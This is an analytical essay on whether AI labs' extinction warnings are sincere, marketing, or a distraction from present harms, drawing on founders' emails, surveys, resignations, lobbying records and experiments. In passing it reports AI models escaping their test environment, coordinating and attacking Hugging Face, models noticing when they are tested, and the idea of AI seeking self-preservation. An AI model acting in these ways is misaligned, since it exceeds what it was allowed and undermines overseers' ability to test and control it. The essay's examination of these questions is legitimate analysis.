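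A subtler version of the premise does not accuse anyone of lying. *The Psychology of AI Doom* describes people who began with mild remarks about AI's dangers, received attention and praise, and became more alarmist over time. Companies can have a similar effect through the people they hire, promote and allow to speak. Seymour asks why Hubinger could publish an extinction estimate with Anthropic's apparent approval, but does not doubt Hubinger's or Coxon's good faith. On this account, companies' interests affect how strongly people hold the belief that AI is dangerous and how often the public hears it, but don't create it. The same account fits sceptics, since a newsletter writer whose subscribers enjoy scorn has a reason to write more of it.

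In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) make the most careful academic attempt to test the warners' honesty. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker contributes honestly to a discussion only if the statement is true, the speaker means it and it respects the norms of the setting. They question whether the speakers mean it because Altman warned about a technology while leading a company whose mission was to build it. Musk signed the pause letter while apparently investing in his own AI company. OpenAI publicly asked for regulation while lobbying to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. They conclude that sincerity is often lacking, but concede that this conclusion is limited because they have no access to the speakers' inner motives.

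They also argue that the warnings are false, because the idea of a machine more intelligent than people is confused. In their view, consciousness and intelligence come from living a human life among other people, and nobody can produce them by arranging matter like a brain. They then ask whether anyone could sincerely make such a poor argument. That is a weak step, since people often sincerely believe poor arguments. Their argument about machine intelligence also doesn't apply to many of the warnings, because a program doesn't have to be conscious, or intelligent in any deep sense, to break into a computer.

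### What a motive does to evidence

The third premise matters most, and some arithmetic shows what is right about it. Suppose someone thinks a new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the company that built it then issues a warning. How much the warning should change that person's mind depends on how likely the company would be to warn if the system were dangerous and how likely it would be to warn if it were not.

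The numbers here and in the table are invented. Suppose the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and the company would warn with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless, and the company warns in 90 of each. Half of its warnings are correct, so a warning should raise belief in the danger from 10 per cent to 50. The table adds companies that are more likely to warn when there is no danger.

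| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Warnings in 100 dangerous cases | Warnings in 900 harmless cases | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 | 540 | about 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 60 | 810 | about 7% |

The second company profits from fear and often warns without cause, so its warning barely changes a listener's belief. The third would warn regardless of the facts, so a listener who knows this learns nothing from its warning. The third premise is therefore right that a motive to exaggerate can leave a warning with no weight as evidence. But the listener's belief then stays at 10 per cent rather than falling to zero.

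A warning is evidence against the danger only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, as in the last row. This is possible, since tobacco companies tried to hide the dangers of their product, and a firm with a harmless product might call it dangerous because it has nothing to lose. But the AI companies would then have to keep quiet about their real dangers while inventing others, and people who make the marketing argument usually give no evidence that the companies do this.

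The same arithmetic applies to reassurances from companies with something to sell. Even if a company's warning is worthless, other people's evidence still counts. Someone who ignores the company and then hears the same warning from an independent researcher, as reliable as the company in the first row, should still end up at 50 per cent. A professor who repeats the company's own safety report is not independent and adds very little.

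Outsiders can do better when the interested party supplies facts that they can check. The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyzes this case. A shrewd decision-maker who knows the subject and what the other side wants may get all the relevant information from a single interested party by treating anything missing as bad news. A poorly informed decision-maker can't generally count on learning everything, even when several interested parties compete. Most people who hear a warning about AI are in the second position. Competition helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, so outsiders learn less from two rival labs that both want to seem powerful than from a lab and someone harmed by its mistake.

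Anthropic's warning that its Claude Mythos model could find unknown flaws in widely used software is partly checkable, because the software's makers can see whether the flaws exist. A company can still mislead people with checkable facts if it leaves some out. Quanta Magazine found that OpenAI had told an alarming story in GPT-4's system card without mentioning the prompts and help people had given the model.

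### Judging a claim and judging its source

The genetic fallacy is treating a claim as false because of where it came from. A landlord who wants tenants out may tell them their building is unsafe, and it may still be unsafe. Soares and Yudkowsky make this point without using the term: "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real." They accept that executives' motives reveal a little about how far to trust them, and they give examples of executives being two-faced. They ask readers to consider instead how a machine smarter than people would behave, and whether anyone knows how to make one friendly.

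The sceptics have a sound reply. A tenant who isn't an engineer can't inspect the foundations and has to decide whether to trust the landlord, and most people are in that position when they hear about superintelligence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman posed the general problem, how a novice should choose between people who claim to be experts, in a 2001 paper with the subtitle *Which Ones Should You Trust?* A guide for legislators, Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, suggests five questions:

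- Can I make sense of the arguments?
- Which experts seem more credible?
- Which side has the numbers?
- Do the experts have relevant interests or biases?
- What are their track records?

It is therefore reasonable for an outsider to ask about interests, but that is one question of five, and people who make the marketing argument often ask only that one. The other four are hard to answer without some knowledge of the subject. Counting experts, for example, depends on who qualifies as one, and Bender complained in Prospect that journalists covering the news of September 2026 treated industry insiders credulously while putting the critics in a "sceptics box".

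Doubts about a source are a reason to disregard its unsupported assurances, but not evidence that other people can examine. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, written after Coxon's resignation, makes this distinction. It dismisses the extinction percentages as spitballing but takes seriously the reports that AI systems often do things their makers didn't intend. It also warns critics that "they're just trying to scare us" suits their assumptions too easily. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found the account of thinking inside the labs plausible.

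Several critics who use the word "marketing" are arguing about the technology. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026) objects that words such as "agents" and "messages" make statistical programs sound like people. The column accepts, however, that OpenAI's programs got out of their test environment, communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, and different vocabulary wouldn't change those events. Seymour makes a more basic objection, that a language model no more has internal goals than a thermostat does. On this view, people who warn about AI see a regular pattern in what a model does, call it a goal and then treat it as a cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. If Seymour is right, warnings about an AI that schemes to survive lose their main support and would be wrong whatever the motives behind them. But programs that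 pursue a badly chosen target would still be dangerous, just as a thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house.

### Is the distraction claim true?

Torben Swoboda of KU Leuven and six co-authors restated the distraction claim as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies focus public debate on the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that may never exist. The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now.

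The co-authors doubt all four effects. They note that executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone worried about AI, and that those from tobacco and energy typically played risks down. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline, so companies still respond to present embarrassments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The co-authors also reject the second premise, because attention isn't a fixed quantity and worry about extinction may draw interest to smaller dangers. They call the claims largely unsupported but allow for some trade-offs, since cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, may do nothing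 to prevent a catastrophe.

One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter of 2023. That is a reason to check what the paper leaves out. Its examples show politicians attending to present harms while the warnings spread, but they can't rule out that politicians would have done more without the warnings. Newsom's veto is also a single decision by one governor.

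The co-authors also examined a second argument, that human failings are behind AI's dangers and nobody needs to study runaway machines. Bode comes close to it, writing that if software escapes control, somebody built a bad product and should be prosecuted, and that talk of a robot king helps that person avoid blame. Sacks similarly told CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." The co-authors agree that fixing human failings would prevent many disasters, but reply that people may have to study the runaway scenarios to learn which failings matter.

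Critics can concede that ordinary readers can worry about two things at once, which experiments on distraction can test. But institutions such as ministries have limited budgets and staff. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in Prospect that if governments write rules for "a future fantasy", they "lose sight of where the real power lies". *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* reports the complaint that people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting students and placing allies in influential positions, and adds that some people on the other side deny any such imbalance.

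The best example is from Britain. According to Westerstrand and colleagues, the government quietly disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics in September 2023. It had set up a taskforce on frontier AI, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, that recruited from DeepMind, Microsoft and several organisations concerned with human extinction. Just before the government's international summit that November, 122 organisations signed a letter complaining that industry dominated the discussion and that the issues their members faced were being neglected. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a world summit will naturally deal with worldwide dangers, as climate summits deal with global warming before local air pollution. That is a fair defence of the summit, but it doesn't explain why the government disbanded the advisory board.

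Kayser-Bril tells a similar story about Brussels. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement, praised voluntary rules for American companies seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. But OpenAI had also lobbied directly against parts of the Act, and lobbyists can get a law weakened without mentioning extinction. In both cases the critics have shown a sequence of events but not that one caused another. The most useful evidence would be budgets showing how much a government or foundation spent on addressing discrimination, surveillance and working conditions before and after it took up extinction risk.

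## What records and conduct show about the motives behind the warnings

Sam Altman warned about the dangers of AI before OpenAI existed, which counts against the claim that AI companies warn about AI in order to sell it. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine could kill everyone without being evil, because it might need resources that people use and treat people much as they treat the bacteria they wash off their hands. A later repost on the forum LessWrong, *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, includes a note that the essay predates the company.

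In June 2015, when Sam Altman was running Y Combinator and already made his living from start-ups, he said in an interview that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). He also said that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research. He already saw AI as both a threat and an investment, but he had no AI model to advertise.

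### What the founders wrote in private

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and left in 2018, later sued the company over its shift toward profit. The lawsuit made many of the founders' private messages public, and LessWrong's *OpenAI Email Archives* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. He suggested a non-profit that would own the technology and give its researchers start-up-style pay if it worked. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

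Altman wrote these messages privately to Musk, not to customers, so they are better evidence of what he believed than a blog post. But he also wanted Musk's money and public support, and because Musk already feared AI, stressing safety was a good way to win him over.

The same June 2015 email contains the passage that best supports the marketing argument. Altman and Musk had been discussing an open letter in favour of regulation. Altman advised waiting until the new lab was under way and then releasing the letter with a message that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Altman was planning a risk warning around a launch, but he also seems to have wanted the regulation. In May he had promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", in a message he had no reason to think the public would read. The email shows that he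 thought about publicity, but it doesn't show that he made up the concern.

The founders said frankly that their public message was mainly meant to attract researchers. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that the announcement mattered most for its appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. Musk also wanted the public to root for them, but in December he wrote that the whole point was to attract top talent. A mission could help a small lab compete with employers that paid more. By February 2016 Brockman was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. This supports a Hacker News commenter's suggestion that Altman's talk of risk helped with recruitment.

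However, Musk and Altman did not mention extinction in the opening paragraphs they drafted for the launch. They promised to benefit humanity, spread AI widely and keep it out of the hands of a few. The founders discussed danger more openly among themselves than in the part of the announcement they expected the press to quote.

OpenAI's founders also described openness differently in private than in public. Musk and Altman had been praising open research in interviews. In January 2016, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that it could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, then told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with hiring. Musk answered, "Yup." That looks bad for OpenAI's candour, although in March Brockman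 proposed telling *Wired* that the lab might one day hold back dangerous technology. The founders were keeping a safety worry out of their sales pitch, whereas the marketing argument predicts that they would have advertised it.

Musk also expressed fear in messages that he had little reason to fake. In 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In February 2023, the month before Musk signed the pause letter, Altman texted him to complain about his attacks on OpenAI. Musk apologised for being hurtful but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). Critics doubted that he meant the letter because he had his own AI company, but his reply makes it more likely that he was frightened of AI and also wanted to be the one who built it.

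### Dario Amodei before Anthropic

Dario Amodei discussed the risks of AI in a July 2017 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. At the time he worked on safety at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit with no product. He said he could see no reason in principle why artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people in all kinds of tasks, couldn't destroy humanity. He called this a "tail risk", an unlikely but terrible outcome, and disagreed with researchers who thought it likely. He put the chance that safety would be manageable at perhaps more than 50 per cent. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue.

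Amodei added that he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI". Nine years later he ran a company that investors valued at more than $1 trillion. When he and his sister Daniela introduced Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the institute described research as the company's goal and commercial value as something for "down the road".

Amodei's warnings have become stronger as his financial stake has grown, as a critic could reasonably expect from a salesman. But AI agents had not broken into other companies in 2017, and they had by September 2026, when he warned about a swarm taking over the internet. His change of tone fits both a sales motive and a response to those events. The interview shows that he saw the danger before he had a product.

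He also said OpenAI was building what it feared because a lab has to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety. Altman made a similar argument in his first email to Musk, that AI was coming anyway and it mattered who got there first. Someone who believes this argument can honestly sign warnings and carry on building, though people often call that a contradiction. But the argument also supports doing what an ambitious founder would want to do, so an outsider can't learn much about executives' motives from either the argument or the building.

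### What the founders wanted for themselves

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's personal notes. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After a meeting with Musk that November, he wrote that it would be nice to be making the billions. The judge quoted from the notes when she sent the case to trial. In a pretrial deposition, Brockman agreed that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but said that "it definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026).

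OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In notes of a September 2017 call, Sutskever suggested stating the mission as minimising existential risk by building friendly AGI. Musk agreed that a new company tied to the mission sounded better than an ordinary one. He had already said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground" as they moved away from non-profit status. OpenAI was defending itself in court and chose these extracts to make Musk look bad.

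The notes are strong evidence that money and reputation mattered to the people running OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about the motives behind the warnings. Brockman was writing about shares and control, and nobody in these passages proposes exaggerating a danger. Sutskever raised existential risk on a private call about company structure, where faking concern would have been odd.

In a November 2017 entry in his notes, Brockman questioned whether Musk's conduct matched his beliefs about AI, a test sceptics now apply to everyone who warns about it. Brockman had been discussing how to raise billions, and noted that Musk was not going to risk his own fortune or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI was coming first and would change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?" The question is fair, though Musk had supplied most of OpenAI's cash up to then.

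### Warners with no AI company to promote

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how it affected the company. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, is a university professor in Montreal. Both now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. They may want attention or influence, but neither man gains from persuading investors that ChatGPT or Claude is powerful. LeCun thinks the risk is effectively zero, so winning the award isn't enough to show who is right.

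Surveys reach less well-known researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. About 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent also agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42 per cent that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Many researchers evidently think the danger deserves attention but is exaggerated.

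Field asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people working in industry 3.57. If staff talked up the danger to benefit their employers, one would expect the industry average to be the lowest. But the industry group had only about 18 people, and many probably worked for companies that don't build frontier models.

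The survey has other weaknesses. Nine in ten people didn't reply, and those who did may care about the subject more than most. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field also belonged to. Field found that the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. He suggests that learning more about the field would make people more concerned, but it is just as plausible that people who already worry about AI read more about it.

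A much larger survey gives similar results. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts received replies from 2,778 researchers, about 15 per cent of those it invited. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, though about two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Field reports that roughly 40 per cent gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. The 5 per cent figure is poor evidence of how large the risk is, because the answers shift with the wording of the question and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effect on the world. But the survey is good evidence that concern about extinction is common among people who don't stand to profit from it.

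### Employees who gave up money

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. Departing staff had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. He refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After reporters exposed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take the shares away. Kokotajlo didn't know he would keep his shares when he refused, so his decision is some of the clearest evidence that a person warning about AI risk believed what they said.

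Jacob Coxon's case is similar, but his sacrifice is harder to measure. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that employees must stay six months before any of their shares become theirs, so he left with none. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and their value might rise if people generally believed that AI was immensely powerful. But he had accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives. His post had 115 million views, and that fame could also be worth money to him.

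Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. He also thought some of his colleagues' fears about OpenAI and China were excessive. Someone performing for an audience would probably have alleged a scandal. He said that models now regularly notice when researchers are testing them, and called this an everyday part of the job.

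Coxon's most useful claim is that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, and that he hears the same people express fear in private. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes the passage in full. If he is right, the companies' public warnings are milder than what their leaders believe. Nobody else can check what he heard, but it fits the 2015 emails, in which the founders also expressed more alarm than they did in their announcement.

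Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also said that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less than Coxon did by resigning, but it was still an awkward thing for a senior employee to say about a company that presents itself as the careful one. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which answers the marketing argument from the left, complains that nobody has explained how a man who attacks a company as he quits could be advertising it. David Sacks's suggestion that somebody "orchestrated" the resignation would explain this, but it needs evidence.

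### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that labs might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

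The letter had support from some company leaders, so it was not a revolt. Amodei signed it himself, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and Anthropic endorsed it the same day. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, adds that OpenAI agreed with the idea of pacing and that Altman had just suggested in an interview that it might be necessary. Employees needed little courage to sign a letter their chief executive supported. Staff at Google and Meta may have taken more of a risk, since Google only repeated that it was committed to safety and Meta declined to comment.

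The letter's request was also modest. The newsletter writer thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. He praises the letter for not spelling out the existential threat, which allowed people with doubts to sign. That was good drafting, but it means we can't assume that all 1,171 signatories expect extinction. Thezvi nevertheless concludes that many employees are "terrified", which goes further than the text. The letter shows that a large number of people inside the labs expect automated research to speed things up and want outside help in controlling it.

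### The graveyard advertisement

The best evidence for the marketing argument is a film advertisement that Anthropic ran in July 2026. It opens with a burning house, then shows surveillance cameras and software scanning faces in a crowd. Voices ask whether AI is safe and who will make the rules. When someone asks who will hit the brakes, it cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. It ends with a hopeful slogan about asking hard questions. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Creatorul Claude sugerează într-o reclamă că AI-ul ar putea ucide omenirea*, the film aired during a World Cup match, and Altman said he had first taken it for a parody.

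Anthropic paid for a commercial to associate its name with fear of AI, so critics don't have to guess whether it was using that fear as marketing. Most AI commercials sell convenience instead. This one fits the version of the marketing argument in which fear makes a company look responsible, since viewers are meant to trust the firm that raises the question. Anthropic's people may still believe in the danger.

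Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed draft documents for selling shares to the public. The film, Amodei's September essay and the resignation dispute all came between that filing and the company's stock-market debut. Critics are right that this was a convenient time for publicity. But Altman was warning about extinction in 2015 and Amodei in 2017, and OpenAI would not have wanted the attack on Hugging Face, which caused much of that summer's alarm.

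### What Anthropic told investors

If fear of AI attracts investors, a company has reason to use it in its prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, has about 94 pages of risk factors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, including the possibility of an AI disaster so costly that no insurer would cover it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and notes that Anthropic presents itself as the company best placed to deal with those risks.

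Lawyers put alarming things in every prospectus, because shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk from them, so the tone of the rest is better evidence of motive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi finds that the company's filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He believes that AI could kill everyone and wanted a stronger warning, so another reader might find the same pages frightening enough. On his reading, though, Anthropic toned down the fear for investors, the audience it would be meant to impress if it were marketing.

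Anthropic's expected valuation doesn't give much support to the fear theory either. It fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion when the prospectus came out, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the most dramatic warnings of the year came between those dates. The article attributes the fall to falling prices across the industry and slower revenue growth, which was 45 per cent in the third quarter, down from 145 per cent in the second. So the fall doesn't prove that warnings repel investors. The figures support little more than The Nation's view that doom talk has neither obviously hurt nor obviously helped the labs in the capital markets.

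The prospectus shows how much Anthropic would lose by acting on its own warnings. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a year without a new model would badly damage the business. According to thezvi, the core of its plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei and the other signatories of the July letter said that this kind of automated research could get out of control. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures could slow it down compared with less careful competitors, which may be true but also advertises how careful it is.

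### Lobbying

A company that asks for regulation in speeches and resists it in private is probably using the speeches as publicity. OpenAI has done something close to this. In 2022 it argued in a paper for European Union officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, a position that would have spared such models the strictest duties in the AI Act. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic risks, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

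Anthropic's record is mixed. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, including limits on the state's power to act before harm occurred. It then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements.

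These positions don't fit the theory that warnings are a plot to crush small competitors with regulation. OpenAI fought the strict bill. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic was asking for rules on itself and its largest rivals. A cynic could say that SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic already did, but that would make it easy for Anthropic to support without making it much of a barrier to newcomers.

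Political spending also divides the industry. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen's investment firm were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. This spending on opposing sides makes it unlikely that the labs are working together to use fear to get regulation. OpenAI's case supports a different criticism, that some executives talk about distant dangers while resisting the rules being proposed.

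### Sacks's charge and the labs' reply

Sacks advised the labs to slow down on their own, which in effect tests their sincerity, since a lab could simply stop if it believed its own warnings. The July letter replies that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to thezvi, Anthropic also said in its prospectus that slowing development would have to involve the whole industry, though it accepted outside evaluators working inside the company.

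The reply describes a real problem. If one lab stops, it loses its customers and its influence over safety, and others build the dangerous system anyway. But every lab can use this reasoning to keep doing what is profitable, so it is reasonable for Sacks to want more than words. Labs can make some sacrifices without waiting for their competitors, such as letting outsiders watch their work. A lab that had made up the dangers it warns about would have little reason to let in people who could find that out.

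The risk of regulatory capture depends on who writes the rules, which companies they bind and who can punish a violation. According to The Nation, which wanted him to go further, Amodei mostly proposed voluntary measures in his September essay and mentioned government regulation only vaguely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also discussing an industry standards body. Established companies that write their own standards could well make them easy for themselves and hard for others.

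Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *The making of Anthropic*, a page from an online archive of executives' interviews, quotes Amodei promising at the exchange to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and not to give way to business or political pressure on safety. Shareholders now have a direct interest in whether he keeps that promise, but the founders control just over half the votes on most matters.

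### How much private records can settle

The trial over OpenAI produced no finding about its founders' honesty because the jury decided that Musk had sued too late. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the judge then dismissed the case. The public is left with documents that each side picked to embarrass the other, and their wording is sometimes in doubt. In one 2017 email, Sutskever's explanation of a mistake reads "given the non-solicit agreement" in the court exhibit and "even the non-solicit agreement" in the version on OpenAI's website. Opponents probably included the worst things they could find, though, and nobody has produced a message in which a founder admits to inventing a danger.

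The private emails show that Altman and Musk held their beliefs about AI risk before they had a product, but not how strongly they would hold them today without the money and attention that have followed. One LessWrong commenter on the emails thought that Musk, and probably Altman, believed they were doing the best thing for humanity, because people tend to believe what suits them. Emails wouldn't reveal that kind of self-deception, since the writer would be sincere. Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up money for their warnings, so self-interest is a poor explanation in their cases, but sincere people can still be wrong about what AI will do.

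## What experiments and polls show about the effects of warnings

Warnings about AI could help to sell it or draw attention away from the harm it does now, whatever the motives behind them. Both would be effects on the audience, so researchers can test for them without knowing what any executive privately believes.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

The most direct test of the distraction claim is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists surveyed 10,800 people in three studies: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

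One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits. The later studies also asked how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

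The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. People also became slightly more inclined, not less, to think AI could cause present harms, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third. The rise in the third study was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing.

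The one sign of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Its participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

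This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses, at least straight away. It tells us less about governments, because participants rated each harm separately and could rate both kinds highly, whereas a ministry has to divide its staff and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether extinction stories affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention, which are the effects that concern critics who complain that Britain disbanded its advisory board on AI ethics. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with several years of news coverage. A better test of the claim about institutions would give civil servants or foundation staff a fixed budget to divide among AI problems after they had read one kind of story or the other.

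Extinction may not be a good subject for capturing public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They blame the weak response to extinction partly on people's reluctance to think about death. They work for campaigning, policy and communications organisations that want the public to demand regulation, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, a company that warned of extinction to distract people from present harms would be choosing a subject that grips people less than the harms do.

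### Does danger make a product more attractive?

Hoes and Gilardi's results support one part of the marketing argument, because stories about AI's dangers raised people's opinion of what AI could do. But the ratings that rose were about catastrophe, and people can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without finding it useful enough to buy.

Psychologists have found that warnings can make some things more appealing, which they call the forbidden fruit effect. In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack gave 360 American college students descriptions of twelve made-up television films. Warning labels increased the students' interest in the violent ones. One explanation is reactance, the theory that people want to reassert their freedom when they feel it is threatened. Another is commodity theory, which predicts that people value things more when they are hard to get.

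Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, point out that earlier experiments usually gave people a very conspicuous warning and very little information about the product. Bushman and Stack, for example, printed their warnings in capitals between asterisks. Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren real DVD and game covers with the age and content symbols at their normal size, and the symbols did not make the products more attractive. A 1992 American experiment with real album covers found that parental advisory stickers made the albums less appealing.

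Age and sex seem to matter too. A 2003 review that combined the earlier experiments found that the attraction of labels rose with age from 8 to about 22 and then declined. The average effect was modest among males and almost absent among females. Bushman found the effect again in 2006 in a sample of 900 people aged 9 to 77, so it isn't confined to the young. Still, students choosing a film are a poor model for a company choosing software, since the company can try the product before paying for it.

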